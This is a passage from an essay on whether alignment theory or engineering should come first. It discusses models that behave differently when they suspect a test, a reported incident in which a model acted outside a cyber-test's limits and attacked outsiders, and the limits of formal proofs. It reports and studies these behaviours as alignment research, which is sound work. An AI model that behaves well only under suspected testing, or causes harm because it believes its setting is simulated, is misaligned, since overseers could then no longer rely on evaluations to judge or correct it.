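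Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight recent models in 100 simulated scenarios. Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders much less often than Mythos 5 did, but their written reasoning much more often included the possibility that they were in an alignment test. The researchers therefore could not confidently say that the newer models were better aligned. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

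A model's beliefs about its situation can bias an alignment test in either direction. If it suspects a test, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may behave worse because it treats the harm as unreal. That bad behaviour still matters, because the model can be wrong about being in a simulation. Anthropic found four incidents in which testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

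The rule about 300 tests fails under these conditions, because it holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. Running 3,000 tests would measure the failure rate in tests more precisely but might reveal nothing new about real use. The problem may get worse as models become more capable and so better at recognising tests.

Researchers can make tests more realistic and study records of ordinary use. They can also look for the network activity that goes with suspecting a test, suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. Simon and colleagues call research on such internal mechanisms largely qualitative and want theorists to make its assumptions precise, such as the assumption that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. Theory is especially valuable here because it could help researchers decide which tests to trust.

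### Can people survive the failures, and is there time to learn from them?

The Wrights could repair a broken glider and try again. So far, AI developers have mostly been able to do the same. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that the July incident caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, which gave researchers several failures to compare. After the four earlier incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

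Failures like these support the case for engineering first, because they are frequent enough to study and mild enough to recover from. But they are weak evidence about a model that could seize power, since people might not be able to correct its first serious failure.

Time limits both approaches. The first part of Prandtl's full theory of finite wings came sixteen years after Kutta's 1902 paper. If a dangerous system were ten years away and a theory took eight, theorists would have to start within two years, perhaps before there was much evidence. If the system were three years away, they could not finish in time, and research that is useful before it is complete would be better. Testing also takes time. The institute published its analysis three months after the incident, and by then it was already comparing Mythos 5 with later models from the same company.

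### When proofs become cheap

AI could shift the balance by doing much of the theorists' work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, including 29,500 intermediate results, in 11 days. Mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort in 2024 to produce one. A month after the Fermat announcement, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 software libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years.

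Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that an AI that makes mistakes can still do this, because a small program checks the proof and rejects it if any step is invalid. The share of wrong proofs approved can therefore stay close to zero however capable the AI becomes. The prediction that graders will fall behind does not apply to work that a machine can check this way.

But a proof covers only the statement that someone chose to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that Claude's proofs apply to particular ways of running the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of the computer. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that people need to have a property before they can verify it. Claude's proofs show that the programs will not crash, which is fairly easy to define,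 but nobody has a precise definition of "does what its users intend".

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example of how a definition can go wrong. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45. An AI system translated a false version, with 51 in place of 45, into formal language and declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. A theorem about alignment could be just as empty. For example, "this AI never disobeys an instruction it has understood" is true of an AI that understands nothing.

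Making proofs easier to produce would still help theorists. They could write down a dozen definitions of a corrigible AI, change one assumption at a time and see which theorems still hold, applying parameter variation to definitions. This could expose definitions that contradict themselves, but it would not show whether any of them describes a real network. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which AI-written models of real software had nearly perfect syntax but scored only about 46 per cent for matching the software's behaviour. As proofs become easier to produce, choosing definitions and comparing them with real systems becomes a larger share of the work, and the comparison requires experiments.

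### Is the old question still worth asking?

The best defence of asking whether theory or engineering should come first is practical. A research director with money for 20 people has to decide whom to hire, and a good theorist may be a poor experimenter. Theory can also take so long that spending more on it later will not make up for neglecting it now. Most importantly, people may get no second attempt with the first system able to seize power. A method that worked on every earlier model might fail on that one, and engineers might have no chance to fix it, even if the fix would take only a week. If nobody can rehearse that situation, as Soares argues, people will have to rely on theory the first time.

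This is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't show that the preparation should be mostly theoretical. The Britannia Bridge also had to work the first time it carried a train, and engineers relying on beam theory alone would have missed the buckling of its plates, which model tests revealed. Soares accepts that a theory of AI could also fail under new conditions where nobody has tested it. The need to succeed on the first attempt is therefore also a reason to keep the new system as close as possible to the last tested one, and to limit what it can do if the theory is wrong.

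The director also has more than two options, because she can compare particular projects by asking what decision each would change and whether the result would arrive in time. Some theory should come first by this standard, since a warning that training will fail on the next generation of models is useful only before developers build that generation. Experiments on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test are just as urgent, because they determine how far every other test can be trusted. A full explanation of how networks learn may come much later. The history gives engineers no reason to wait for it, but the case for funding it gets stronger if tests become less trustworthy as models improve.
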